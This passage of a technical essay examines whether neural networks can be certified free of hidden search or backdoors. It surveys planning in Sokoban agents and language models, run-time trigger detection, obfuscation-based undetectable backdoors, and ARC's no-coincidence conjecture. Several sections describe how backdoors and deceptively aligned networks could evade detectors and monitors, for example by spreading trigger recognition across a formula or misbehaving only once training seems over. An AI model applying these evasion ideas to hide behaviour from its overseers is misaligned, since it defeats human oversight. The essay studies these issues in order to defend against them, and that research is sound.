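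Ordinary training can therefore produce search, and researchers can understand some of it in detail. Taufeeque and colleagues understood the mechanism well enough to get a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level, which they did by increasing its path-lengthening weights by a factor of 1.4. But they could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels, and a certificate would have to cover those too.

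### Planning in language models

Language models are harder to study because their tasks rarely have a single correct plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it. Under this definition, being able to decode the word from the activations is not enough.

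Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model must choose "an" rather than "a" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently. It had internal features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely. Switching such features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold helped in cases where the models had failed.

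The same models showed little planning over longer distances. When completing rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the rest of the line to fit it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also describes the evidence for planning during text generation as limited and mostly short-term.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets written by three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the end of the first line could predict the rhyme the model would use at the end of the second. They replaced the activations at that point with ones from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those models continued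 to rely on the activations at the rhyming word itself.

These experiments show some planning but do not establish search, because a model can settle on a future word without scoring several candidates. The models tested are also weaker than today's leading ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so the lack of long-range planning in their models is only weak evidence that stronger models lack it too.

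### What the detectors might miss

In these studies, researchers looked for search or planning where they had good reason to expect it. The Sokoban agent's behaviour had suggested planning since 2019, and Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead. Their successes show that the methods can work, but not how often they fail. If a hundred trained networks contained search and researchers found it in only five, the published successes would look much the same as if only those five had contained it.

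If a certifier accepts every network in which its detector finds nothing, its false acceptance rate equals the detector's miss rate. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in all five Sokoban networks they examined. Even if those five were a random sample of networks with search, a detector that missed as many as 45% of such networks would still succeed on all five about one time in twenty. Suppose half of all networks contain search, and a detector misses 45% of those that do but never raises a false alarm. After it finds nothing, the chance that the network contains search is still 0.45/1.45, or about 31%.

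In some cases, one method missed what another found. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles for which Leela's intermediate layers favoured the right move but its final output did not. Someone who watched only the network's moves could easily have concluded that it had not looked ahead, but probes and interventions showed that look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Later layers overrode the result, apparently because of a bias towards safer play. When the researchers weakened that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

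Internal methods can miss things too. Cruz found that in two of the puzzle types, patching any single attention head had little effect, though the same method worked well in others. Probes also detected information about the opponent's moves where patching gave no clear evidence that the network used it.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui changed attention heads at the end of the first line one at a time and saw no measurable effect. Changing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyming word had almost no effect either. Changing the top five together produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. A detector that tested components separately would have missed this mechanism, and testing every possible group of heads quickly becomes impractical.

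### An experiment to estimate the miss rate

To measure how often a detector misses search, researchers need networks that they know contain search without relying on the detector. They could build several hundred small networks for puzzles like Sokoban. In half of them, they would first train selected neurons to hold the scores of candidate plans, then drop this requirement and continue with ordinary training. Changing the scores after training would show whether they still determined which plan the network chose. Some of these networks should search only on rare inputs, because a network that rarely searches still contains search.

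The other half would start with a lookup table written into the weights and then go through the same further training. The researchers would check that the table still determined the answers, and they would match the two groups for size and accuracy. They would use the lookup-table networks to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm.

A separate team would then examine the weights without knowing which networks contained search or how many did. It would have to fix its method and flagging threshold beforehand. If it missed none of 59 networks with search, the researchers could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 5%. To show that the rate was below 1%, they would need 299 such networks with no misses. They should also report separate rates for different architectures and for dormant search, because a detector could do well on average and still usually fail on one type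 of network.

This estimate would apply to networks like the ones in the test. Search that develops in ordinary training might take forms that the researchers did not think to build. To study it, they could run two different detectors on a large set of ordinarily trained networks and confirm each discovery with interventions. Suppose the first detector finds search in 40 networks, the second finds it in 30, and 20 networks are on both lists. The first detector found 20 of the second's 30, which suggests that it misses about a third. The estimated total is then 40 × 30/20 = 60 networks with search, of which both detectors missed about ten.

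Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. The calculation assumes that the two detectors fail independently. If both detect only plans that a simple probe can decode, they will tend to miss the same networks, and the true miss rate will be higher than the estimate.

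## Detecting triggers at run time and removing backdoors without finding them

A certifier has to judge a network before anyone uses it, so its verdict must cover every input that might arrive. A defender at run time only has to decide whether to trust the network's answer to one input. If that input carries a trigger, the defender has a working trigger to examine, which someone inspecting the weights in advance does not. For example, nobody without the key can produce an input that opens a signature gate, but once such an input arrives, anyone who can read the weights can see the signature check succeed.

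A user might also not need to know whether a network has a backdoor. If some procedure makes a network's answers safe either way, the user can apply it to every network without looking for backdoors.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. It concerns a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, and it has four steps:

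1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It must differ from *f* at *x*\*, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender can read the function's full description and sample more inputs, and then has to say which case it is.

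The class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The attacker has to commit to *f* before seeing the trigger. To see why, consider again the functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere, and suppose there are many equally likely inputs. If the attacker could see *x*\* first, it could choose the *f* that has its 1 at *x*\*, then make *f*\* by moving the 1 to another random input. It would then be removing a backdoor rather than inserting one. Whether the defender received *f* or *f*\*, it would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than guessing.

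Under the actual rules, the trigger is drawn at random after *f* is fixed, with its single 1 at some input *a*. The trigger is almost certainly a different input, where *f* outputs 0, so the backdoored function must output 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A defender who raises the alarm whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input loses only if that input is *a*, and so wins 1,023 times in 1,024.

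If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would also be impossible in general. The attacker could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose an input where they differ as the trigger, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

An unlimited defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, *d* is 1, because no function in the class outputs 1 on two inputs. For neural networks, according to ARC, *d* is similar to the number of weights.

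Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence lies between 1 − 15*dε* and 1 − (*d* − 1)*ε*/2, with either bound replaced by 1/2 if it falls below 1/2. The defender can therefore win nearly always if *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*, but has no such guarantee otherwise.

The winning method adapts a 2022 result about poisoned training data. The defender samples some random inputs, labels them with the function it received, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the received function's answer. This works because *f* and *f*\* differ on so few inputs that a modest sample usually contains none of them, so the new function resembles the original even if the defender received the backdoored one.

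Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the two functions differ on one input in a million. The proof uses samples of 200,000 inputs, and each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a point where the functions differ. With correct labels, a known prediction method errs at most 0.5% of the time, so the defender raises a false alarm on at most 1% of clean inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers. Voting makes the 20% risk very small. With 2,000 votes, the chance that it affects a quarter of them is at most e^(−10), or about 0.005%. The defender wins about 98.5% of the time. If the functions differed on one input in a thousand, no method could guarantee winning more than 50.05% of the time.

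The game presents a trigger half the time, which makes the defender look more effective than it would be in real use, where triggers would be far rarer. A 1% false alarm rate on a million ordinary inputs means 10,000 false alarms.

The method also needs 400 million labelled inputs in this example, and the prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that draws a single function at random from the neighbourhood of the one the defender received, with closer functions more likely. The neighbourhoods of *f* and *f*\* are nearly the same, so the draw hardly depends on which function the defender received. The guarantee is only slightly weaker, and a defender could approximate the method by adding noise to a network's weights instead of training new networks.

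### Defenders with limited time

A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate any function in it well from random examples. Every such class is also efficiently defendable if *ε* is below some inverse polynomial. The defender uses the learning algorithm in place of the slow prediction method. The proof needs 922 votes for 99% confidence.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a related argument about backdoors installed by tampering with the training data. The network had to learn to recognize the trigger from labelled examples, so a defender with white-box access and labelled examples of triggers faces no cryptographic barrier. Giving the network a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key arrives with the input, the defender sees it, and otherwise the key can only have affected the network through the labels in the poisoned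 data. The defender's difficulty is getting examples of triggers.

A class of functions can be defendable even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2^*n* functions whose outputs are random. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function to choose. If each function may also have one hard-coded exception, the attacker can insert a backdoor, but the defender can check whether the input is the exception.

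For general circuits, however, efficient defence fails if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the keyholder can make a punctured key, which works on every input except a chosen one. The output at that input looks random even to someone who holds the punctured key.

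The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs. Three changes turn the clean case into the backdoored one, and no efficient defender can detect any of them:

1. Replace the random input that accompanies *f* with the trigger *x*\*. The trigger is also random and *f* does not depend on it, so nothing the defender sees has a different distribution.
2. Inside the program, replace the key with one punctured at *x*\*, and store the correct output for *x*\* separately. The program still computes the same function, so iO hides the change once both versions are padded to equal size.
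3. Flip the stored output. Nobody can work out the correct bit from the punctured key, so an efficient test that noticed the flip would break the pseudorandom function.

The resulting function *f*\* differs from *f* only on the trigger. An efficient defender who is given the trigger still does only negligibly better than guessing. The flipped bit could also come from a search, since iO would hide whether the program stores the bit or searches for it. This last step is an inference from the definition of iO and is not part of the published proof.

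Only the limit on the defender's computing time protects the attacker here. For 128-bit inputs and circuits that take a billion bits to describe, *d* is at most a billion and *ε* is 2^−128. A defender with unlimited computing time would therefore lose with a probability of at most about 4 × 10^−29.

Computing after the input arrives can still give a defender a real advantage. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove this for adversarial inputs under several cryptographic assumptions. They construct tasks with many valid answers for which a defender that spends about *S* steps on training and √*S* more on each batch of inputs can withstand attackers with a budget of order *S*. For *S* = 10^12, that is roughly a million extra steps per batch, ignoring polynomial factors. No fixed model published after the same amount of training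 can withstand these attackers if running it takes far fewer than √*S* steps. The tasks are contrived for the proof and don't involve backdoors.

### Checking how the answer came about

Decision trees allow a much faster defence than voting. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches on its value, and gives the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that takes *k* different bits to reach receives a fraction 2^−*k* of them. The defender counts how many bits the tree read before answering and flags the input if there were too many.

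Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender wants 99% confidence, and *f* and *f*\* differ on fewer than one input in ten billion. The defender then raises the alarm at 17 bits or more. Each leaf that deep receives fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs, so at most 1,000 such leaves cause false alarms on less than 1% of random inputs.

A trigger almost always sets off the alarm. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves as the trigger. If both leaves were at depth 16 or less, the trees would disagree on at least one input in 2^32, or about one in four billion, which is too many. So at least one of the leaves must be deeper. Since the trigger is random, it is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original tree, so the deep leaf is probably in the other tree.

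Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer and never runs it on another input. Thomas Read found an example in which a mechanistic defence for logic formulas fails. That defence flags an input when some gate receives a rare combination of signals. In his example, the clean formula outputs 1 when the last two of its *n* input bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 on one more input, in which every bit except the last is 1.

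If the backdoored formula had a separate part for the trigger, that part would switch on for only one random input in 2^(*n*−1), or about one in 500 million for *n* = 30. Read's version spreads the recognition of the trigger so evenly through the formula that every gate receives every combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. No single gate therefore does anything unusual when the trigger arrives. A search that ran rarely but used the same parts of the network as ordinary computation might escape a monitor in the same way.

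### Averaging over noisy copies

A user can try to stop triggers from working without looking for them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of randomized smoothing for networks whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The user makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each coordinate of each copy, runs the network on the copies and averages the outputs. About 1,060 copies are enough to estimate the true average to within 0.1, 99% of the time.

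Whatever the network computes, changing the input by a distance *r* changes the smoothed answer by at most about 3.84*r*/*σ*. More noise protects better but blurs the answer. If the inputs are distributed uniformly over some region, and the correct answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, smoothing adds an average error of at most 2*Lσ*√*d*, where *d* is now the number of input coordinates.

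With 10,000 input coordinates, *L* = 0.00005 and *σ* = 10, a trigger of length 1 can move the answer by at most 0.38, and smoothing adds an error of at most 0.1. The example key for the random Fourier features backdoor had length 20, so the user would have to raise *σ* to 200 to limit its effect to 0.38. The bound on the added error would then be 2, the full width of the output range, so it would guarantee nothing.

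An attacker who knows *σ* can get around the smoothing by using a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could also make a signature gate tolerate the noise. They therefore recommend smoothing only with caution. The user can at least measure the loss of accuracy on test data, and the limit on what small triggers can do holds even if the assumptions about the task are wrong.

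Smoothing has a second weakness when the attacker targets particular inputs. Suppose a tax authority buys a network that flags fraudulent returns, and the seller wants it to clear one person. The seller can corrupt the network's answers on that person's return and on everything close to it. The network then gives the corrupt answer on every noisy copy of the return too, while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

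### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors by querying the network on inputs that look like ordinary data, rather than on inputs close to the suspicious one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results. All three steps are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when asked directly.

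Under the paper's definition of backdoor removal, the resulting network must be close to a draw from a clean distribution that depends only on the task, whichever accurate network the user started with. The attacker's choices then have almost no influence on the result. The user can check the starting network's average accuracy on fresh examples, but has to assume that the task has a suitable structure.

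Weighted sums of a few parities are one suitable family of functions. If every weight is large enough, an accurate network must also correlate with each of these parities, whichever inputs it gets wrong. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds the parities by querying the network. The user then estimates the weights from honest examples and discards the network. For functions of 1,000 bits whose parities involve at most about ten bits each, the weights are at least 0.002, and the network's error rate must be on the order of one in a million.

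This takes polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that learning such functions from random examples alone does not. The network can therefore save the user work without having to be trusted. The replacement also contains no search, since it only adds up parities. But a developer would hardly need a network capable of search for such a simple task.

When the correct answer is a linear function of the input, the user can correct the network's answers one at a time. The user picks two random points on a straight line through the input, gets the network's answers at both, and uses them to calculate the answer at the input. Each point is individually distributed like ordinary data, on which the network is accurate. The user repeats this several times and takes the median to handle occasional bad answers.

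The number of queries does not grow with the number of input coordinates, but the errors do. With 100 coordinates, guaranteeing an answer to within $1,000 requires a network that is accurate to within 50 cents on nearly all inputs. The attacker can still steer the answer within that $1,000 margin. A refined version prevents systematic steering if the noise in the true labels is benign. For polynomials of degree 3 in 100 coordinates, errors can grow by a factor of roughly 700 million (900³), ignoring constants.

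These methods need only black-box access, and they protect inputs that the attacker picks. In the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker picks the task, but the trigger is random. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* can let the attacker pick the input because it assumes that the task comes from nature and because it requires only that outputs be accurate on average, not that they exactly match the original function's.

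Correcting answers one at a time leaves the network running, along with any search inside it. The corrections limit how a hidden search can affect the answer, but the user learns nothing about whether the network contains one.

### Detectors for trained networks

No theorem guarantees a run-time defence for large trained networks, so researchers have tested detectors experimentally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They built detectors from the models' internal activity on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested the detectors on harder questions with new names from both groups.

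Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. It had access to unlabelled test questions, and detectors without that access did somewhat worse. On Llama, every average for tasks other than arithmetic was below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. No detector worked on all models and tasks, and they conclude that the technique is not ready for high-stakes use.

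A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), did much better on standard backdoors. It repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights and records how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the network handles the new input in the usual way, the losses should rise and fall together. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact has to depend on weight changes that barely affect the trusted inputs, so the loss on a triggered input tends to move separately. This resembles the idea of sampling functions near the one received.

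On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 out of 1 on a benchmark score across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it scored at least 0.98 on the measure that Johnston and colleagues used, even for models trained to hide their backdoors from detectors that read activations. These are strong results, but researchers planted all the backdoors, and none of the backdoors used iO or any other technique with a security proof.

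### What an alarm reveals about search

In the heater example, the controller normally reads its table but runs a hidden scoring routine when it receives a secret code. A run-time detector might well detect when the code arrives and the answer changes. The alarm would be evidence of something unusual, but not of a search, because a second hidden table could set it off too.

The controller that scores all eight settings every time would never set off an alarm, because searching is its normal behaviour and it has no original function to depart from. The method of Keenan and colleagues has the same limit. It treats behaviour on the trusted inputs as normal, so a search that runs on all of them counts as normal too. The Sokoban networks in which researchers found search use it routinely, so this kind of detector would have missed it.

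Run-time detection is better suited to deceptive alignment, where the worry is that a network will behave differently on rare inputs. ARC argues that the condition on *ε* is reasonable in this case, because if a deceptive network and a well-behaved one differed on more than about one input in *d*, ordinary training would often encounter the differences and remove them. This assumes that the amount of training data is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

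But ARC doubts that the voting defence would carry over to deceptive networks, because the game's trigger is random, while a deceptive network's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves. Voting works in the game because the defender's samples miss the trigger and the newly learned functions behave normally on it. Newly trained networks might develop the same deceptive reasoning as the original and misbehave on the same inputs. The vote would then agree with the original network, and the defender would raise no alarm.

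Other ways of finding a more "normal" function nearby could fail for a similar reason. Planning towards a goal may be a simpler and more general strategy than many separate habits. If so, a preference for simple or typical functions could favour the deceptive network.

Christiano and colleagues see more promise in mechanistic defences. A network that infers it is no longer in training must do so through some internal process, and that process would be active on the inputs where the network misbehaves and inactive on most others. A defence that recognized this process would not need the trigger to be random. So far they have few examples of such defences, and decision trees are far simpler than any network that could reason about its training. ARC also suggests changing the game so that the attacker can choose any trigger that passes a test that takes a lot of computation to run. That would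 be closer to the case of a network that misbehaves only once it has convincing evidence that training is over.

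## Certificates based on training records, supplied explanations or restricted networks

The argument that no efficient certifier can rule out search assumes that the certifier is given only the weights and has to accept obfuscated networks. Developers who want a certificate can make the task easier by handing over records of how they trained the network, supplying an explanation of how it works, or building a network too limited to search through many candidates.

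### Records of how the weights arose

As ARC notes, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily tell a clean function from a backdoored one. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, for example, the key is a vector *z* that produces colliding inputs. The paper shows that a trainer can prove the backdoor was planted by revealing *z*, since anyone can then run the network on an all-zero input and on *z* and check that the outputs nearly match.

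A key can only prove that a backdoor exists. A trainer who planted nothing has no key to reveal, and a dishonest trainer can claim the same. To prove innocence, a trainer has to account for the whole process that produced the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested doing this with verifiable delegation, in which the trainer attaches a proof that it ran an agreed algorithm correctly. The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because their white-box backdoors follow the algorithm faithfully and tamper only with those. They list three options:

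- The verifier supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together by a coin-flipping protocol.

The first option is the simplest, but it requires everyone else to trust the verifier, who could plant a backdoor by supplying tampered numbers. Coin flipping avoids this problem. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the string and prevents the server from changing it later. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 wherever an odd number of strings have a 1. For example, 0110 and 1011 combine to give 1101. The result is random if at least one string is random and independent of the others. A server that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its string, so the protocol needs a rule that stops it from forcing a fresh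 start.

For the second option, the trainer could expand a short public seed with a fixed generator and prove that it did so. It might still try many seeds and keep the one that suits it best, but this would hardly help it plant the Fourier-feature backdoor. In the earlier example with 100 hidden units, honestly generated weights fit a secret direction chosen in advance with a probability of about 10^−170, and a trillion attempts raise this only to 10^−158. Weaker biases are easier to select for, so it is safer for someone else to choose the seed.

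Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that producing a proof of training takes considerably more work than the training itself. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. Checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and a trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger.

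Spot checks take less computation. The trainer could save the weights at regular intervals, dividing the training into 1,000 stretches, and the verifier could rerun ten of them at random. This would take 1% of the computation used for training, but if the trainer tampered with only one stretch, the verifier would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious problem when the client relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power. If the trainer also designs the algorithm, a valid proof shows only that the trainer followed its own design. That design can include starting weights that already contain a program, like those Abbe and Sandon constructed.

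Even a perfect proof of honest training would certify only where the weights came from, which rules out planted search but not search that training produced by itself. Researchers found search in the Sokoban networks, which came from ordinary training. If one honest run in five produced a network with search, a proof that the run was honest would leave the chance of search at 20%.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

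A developer could instead supply an explanation that helps the certifier understand the weights. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believe suitable explanations exist. They base this belief on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. They turned the principle into a precise conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

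The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so that one can run the circuit backwards. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. *P*(*C*) is the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier *V* that receives *C* and an advice string *π* and meets two conditions:

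- Whenever *P*(*C*) is true, some *π* makes *V* accept, and this *π* is no longer than a fixed polynomial in the size of *C*.
- For 99% of randomly generated circuits, *V* rejects *C* whatever advice of that length it receives.

A random circuit could, for instance, have *n*² layers of *n* randomly wired gates, each drawn from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

The property would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random permutation. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. We would expect 1,024 such cases, and the probability of none is about e^(−1024), or 10^−445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

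The 99% makes the conjecture much weaker. If *V* could never accept a circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every logic puzzle without a solution would then have a short proof that it has none, which most complexity theorists doubt.

For any puzzle on *n* bits, one can build a circuit that reads three *n*-bit blocks, *x*, *y* and *z*. The circuit leaves *z* alone if *x* solves the puzzle and flips every bit of *z* otherwise. If *z* starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros only when *x* is a solution. The circuit therefore has property *P* exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

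### What the conjecture would give a certifier

The verifier in the conjecture would not certify the absence of search, because *P* depends only on a circuit's outputs, while search depends on how a network computes them. The absence of search is also not a surprising coincidence, since we would expect most random circuits to contain no search of any size. An explanation could point out a search that exists, but to show that none exists it would have to account for everything the network does. ARC aims for explanations this complete, though it doesn't expect people to be able to read them.

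*V*'s acceptance of a circuit would also be weaker than a proof that it has property *P*. Neyman describes a circuit that ignores the first *n* bits of its input and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. Such a circuit has the property with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. Because *V* has to accept every circuit that has the property, pointing out the ignored bits should be enough for acceptance, even though most such circuits lack the property.

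The conjecture requires only that an explanation exist, so it can hold even for obfuscated circuits, which are natural candidates for counterexamples because they can have property *P* for reasons that nobody can see. Suppose someone obfuscates the bit-flipping circuit by local mixing, which repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for equivalent ones. The advice can list every swap, and the verifier can undo them one at a time to recover the plain circuit. Someone who has only the finished circuit may have no efficient way to find that list.

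Kalavasis and colleagues use a harder test, a gate that opens only for a seed *u* with *G*(*u*) = *r*, where *G* is a pseudorandom generator. If finding such a seed is the puzzle in the three-block circuit, the circuit has property *P* exactly when *r* has no seed. Nearly every random *r* has none, so *V* must accept with some advice in nearly every case. When the attacker has chosen *r* = *G*(*s*), the property fails, but the conjecture still allows *V* to accept, because these circuits make up a tiny share of random ones. A verifier that never wrongly accepted would provide short proofs that strings have no seed, and nobody knows how to construct such proofs for a secure generator. So even if the conjecture is true, a certifier could be unable to tell whether a hidden search can run.

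### Evidence for and against the conjecture

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that small reversible circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but it is unclear whether larger ones do too. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A certifier might then have to use a working verifier without a proof that it works.

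*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. A respondent to the essay points out that a stronger assumption would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a verifier with a low enough error rate would make no errors at all. The respondent considers it unlikely that anyone could easily show such an equivalence.

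Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and they proved that very wide, deep networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs.

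Ordinary ReLU fails this test. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one ReLU layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.40 from the ReLU's output makes its average zero, and small correlations then shrink by about a quarter per layer. For such networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new rare property, that no input in a given set produces an output with only negative entries. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They argue that rare behaviour probably leaves detectable structure if it is, and that inscrutable circuits may be common, including inside AI models, if it is false.

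The most awkward case for the informal principle is the Hadamard conjecture in pure mathematics. The conjecture is that, for every multiple of four, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but according to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an essay by a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, the group could not find any simple reason for it. ARC therefore has to suppose either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the explanation. This casts doubt on the principle but is not a counterexample to ARC's conjecture about circuits.

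### Building the explanation during training

A certifier cannot use an explanation that nobody can find. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named finding explanations as the main technical risk in its plans. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes running an explaining algorithm alongside training. This algorithm would have access to every random choice and weight update, and would build the explanation as the network trained. ARC hopes that this would take about as much computing as the training itself.

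A second algorithm, the estimator, would use the explanation to predict how the network behaves on average. The aim is to be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each failure's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10^−18. Without that knowledge, it would take around 10^18 samples to see one catastrophe.

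*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper, distinguishes this kind of estimate from a proof. A proof verifier reaches no conclusion until it has a proof, while an estimator always gives a best guess based on the arguments it has received, and new arguments can change that guess. If the estimator is given only the fact that *r* looks random, it should put the chance that any seed opens the gate at about 2^−128. If it is also given the seed, it should raise this to 1, so a dishonest developer would leave the seed out.

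ARC's proposal does not require the estimator to check the explanation. ARC considered a version that does, but the estimator would take longer by a factor equal to the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. An outside certifier would therefore need evidence that the explaining algorithm was run honestly, which brings back the burden of proving how training was done.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives obfuscation as the reason for watching training. If weights can be obfuscated, analysing the finished network is hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to record each new structure as it forms. This requires access to training from the start. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a company might only fine-tune a model it trained years earlier, in which case ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

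The successes measured so far are on random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) predict the average output of a given network without running any inputs through it. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and higher-order statistics for each layer in turn. For networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth, they prove that it is more efficient than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, provided the required error is small enough. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

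These networks need no explanation, however, because their random weights contain no learned mechanism. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an explanation has to supply the structure. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* put the chance that the ambitious plan succeeds at about zero, while its author's colleagues usually said 10–20%. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had since become more concrete and easier to test. The reply describes a single explanation, about as large as the network, that would help answer typical questions about the network.

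If the plan worked, the certificate would be an estimate that the network rarely does something defined as catastrophic on a specified distribution of inputs. That could be more useful than a certificate about search, but it would not rule out a search inside the network.

### How much search fits in one pass

A certifier could also decline to certify any network above a certain size or depth. This drops the requirement that it accept a distribution that includes large obfuscated networks. Obfuscation can't hide a network's size, so the certifier can enforce the limit even on obfuscated networks.

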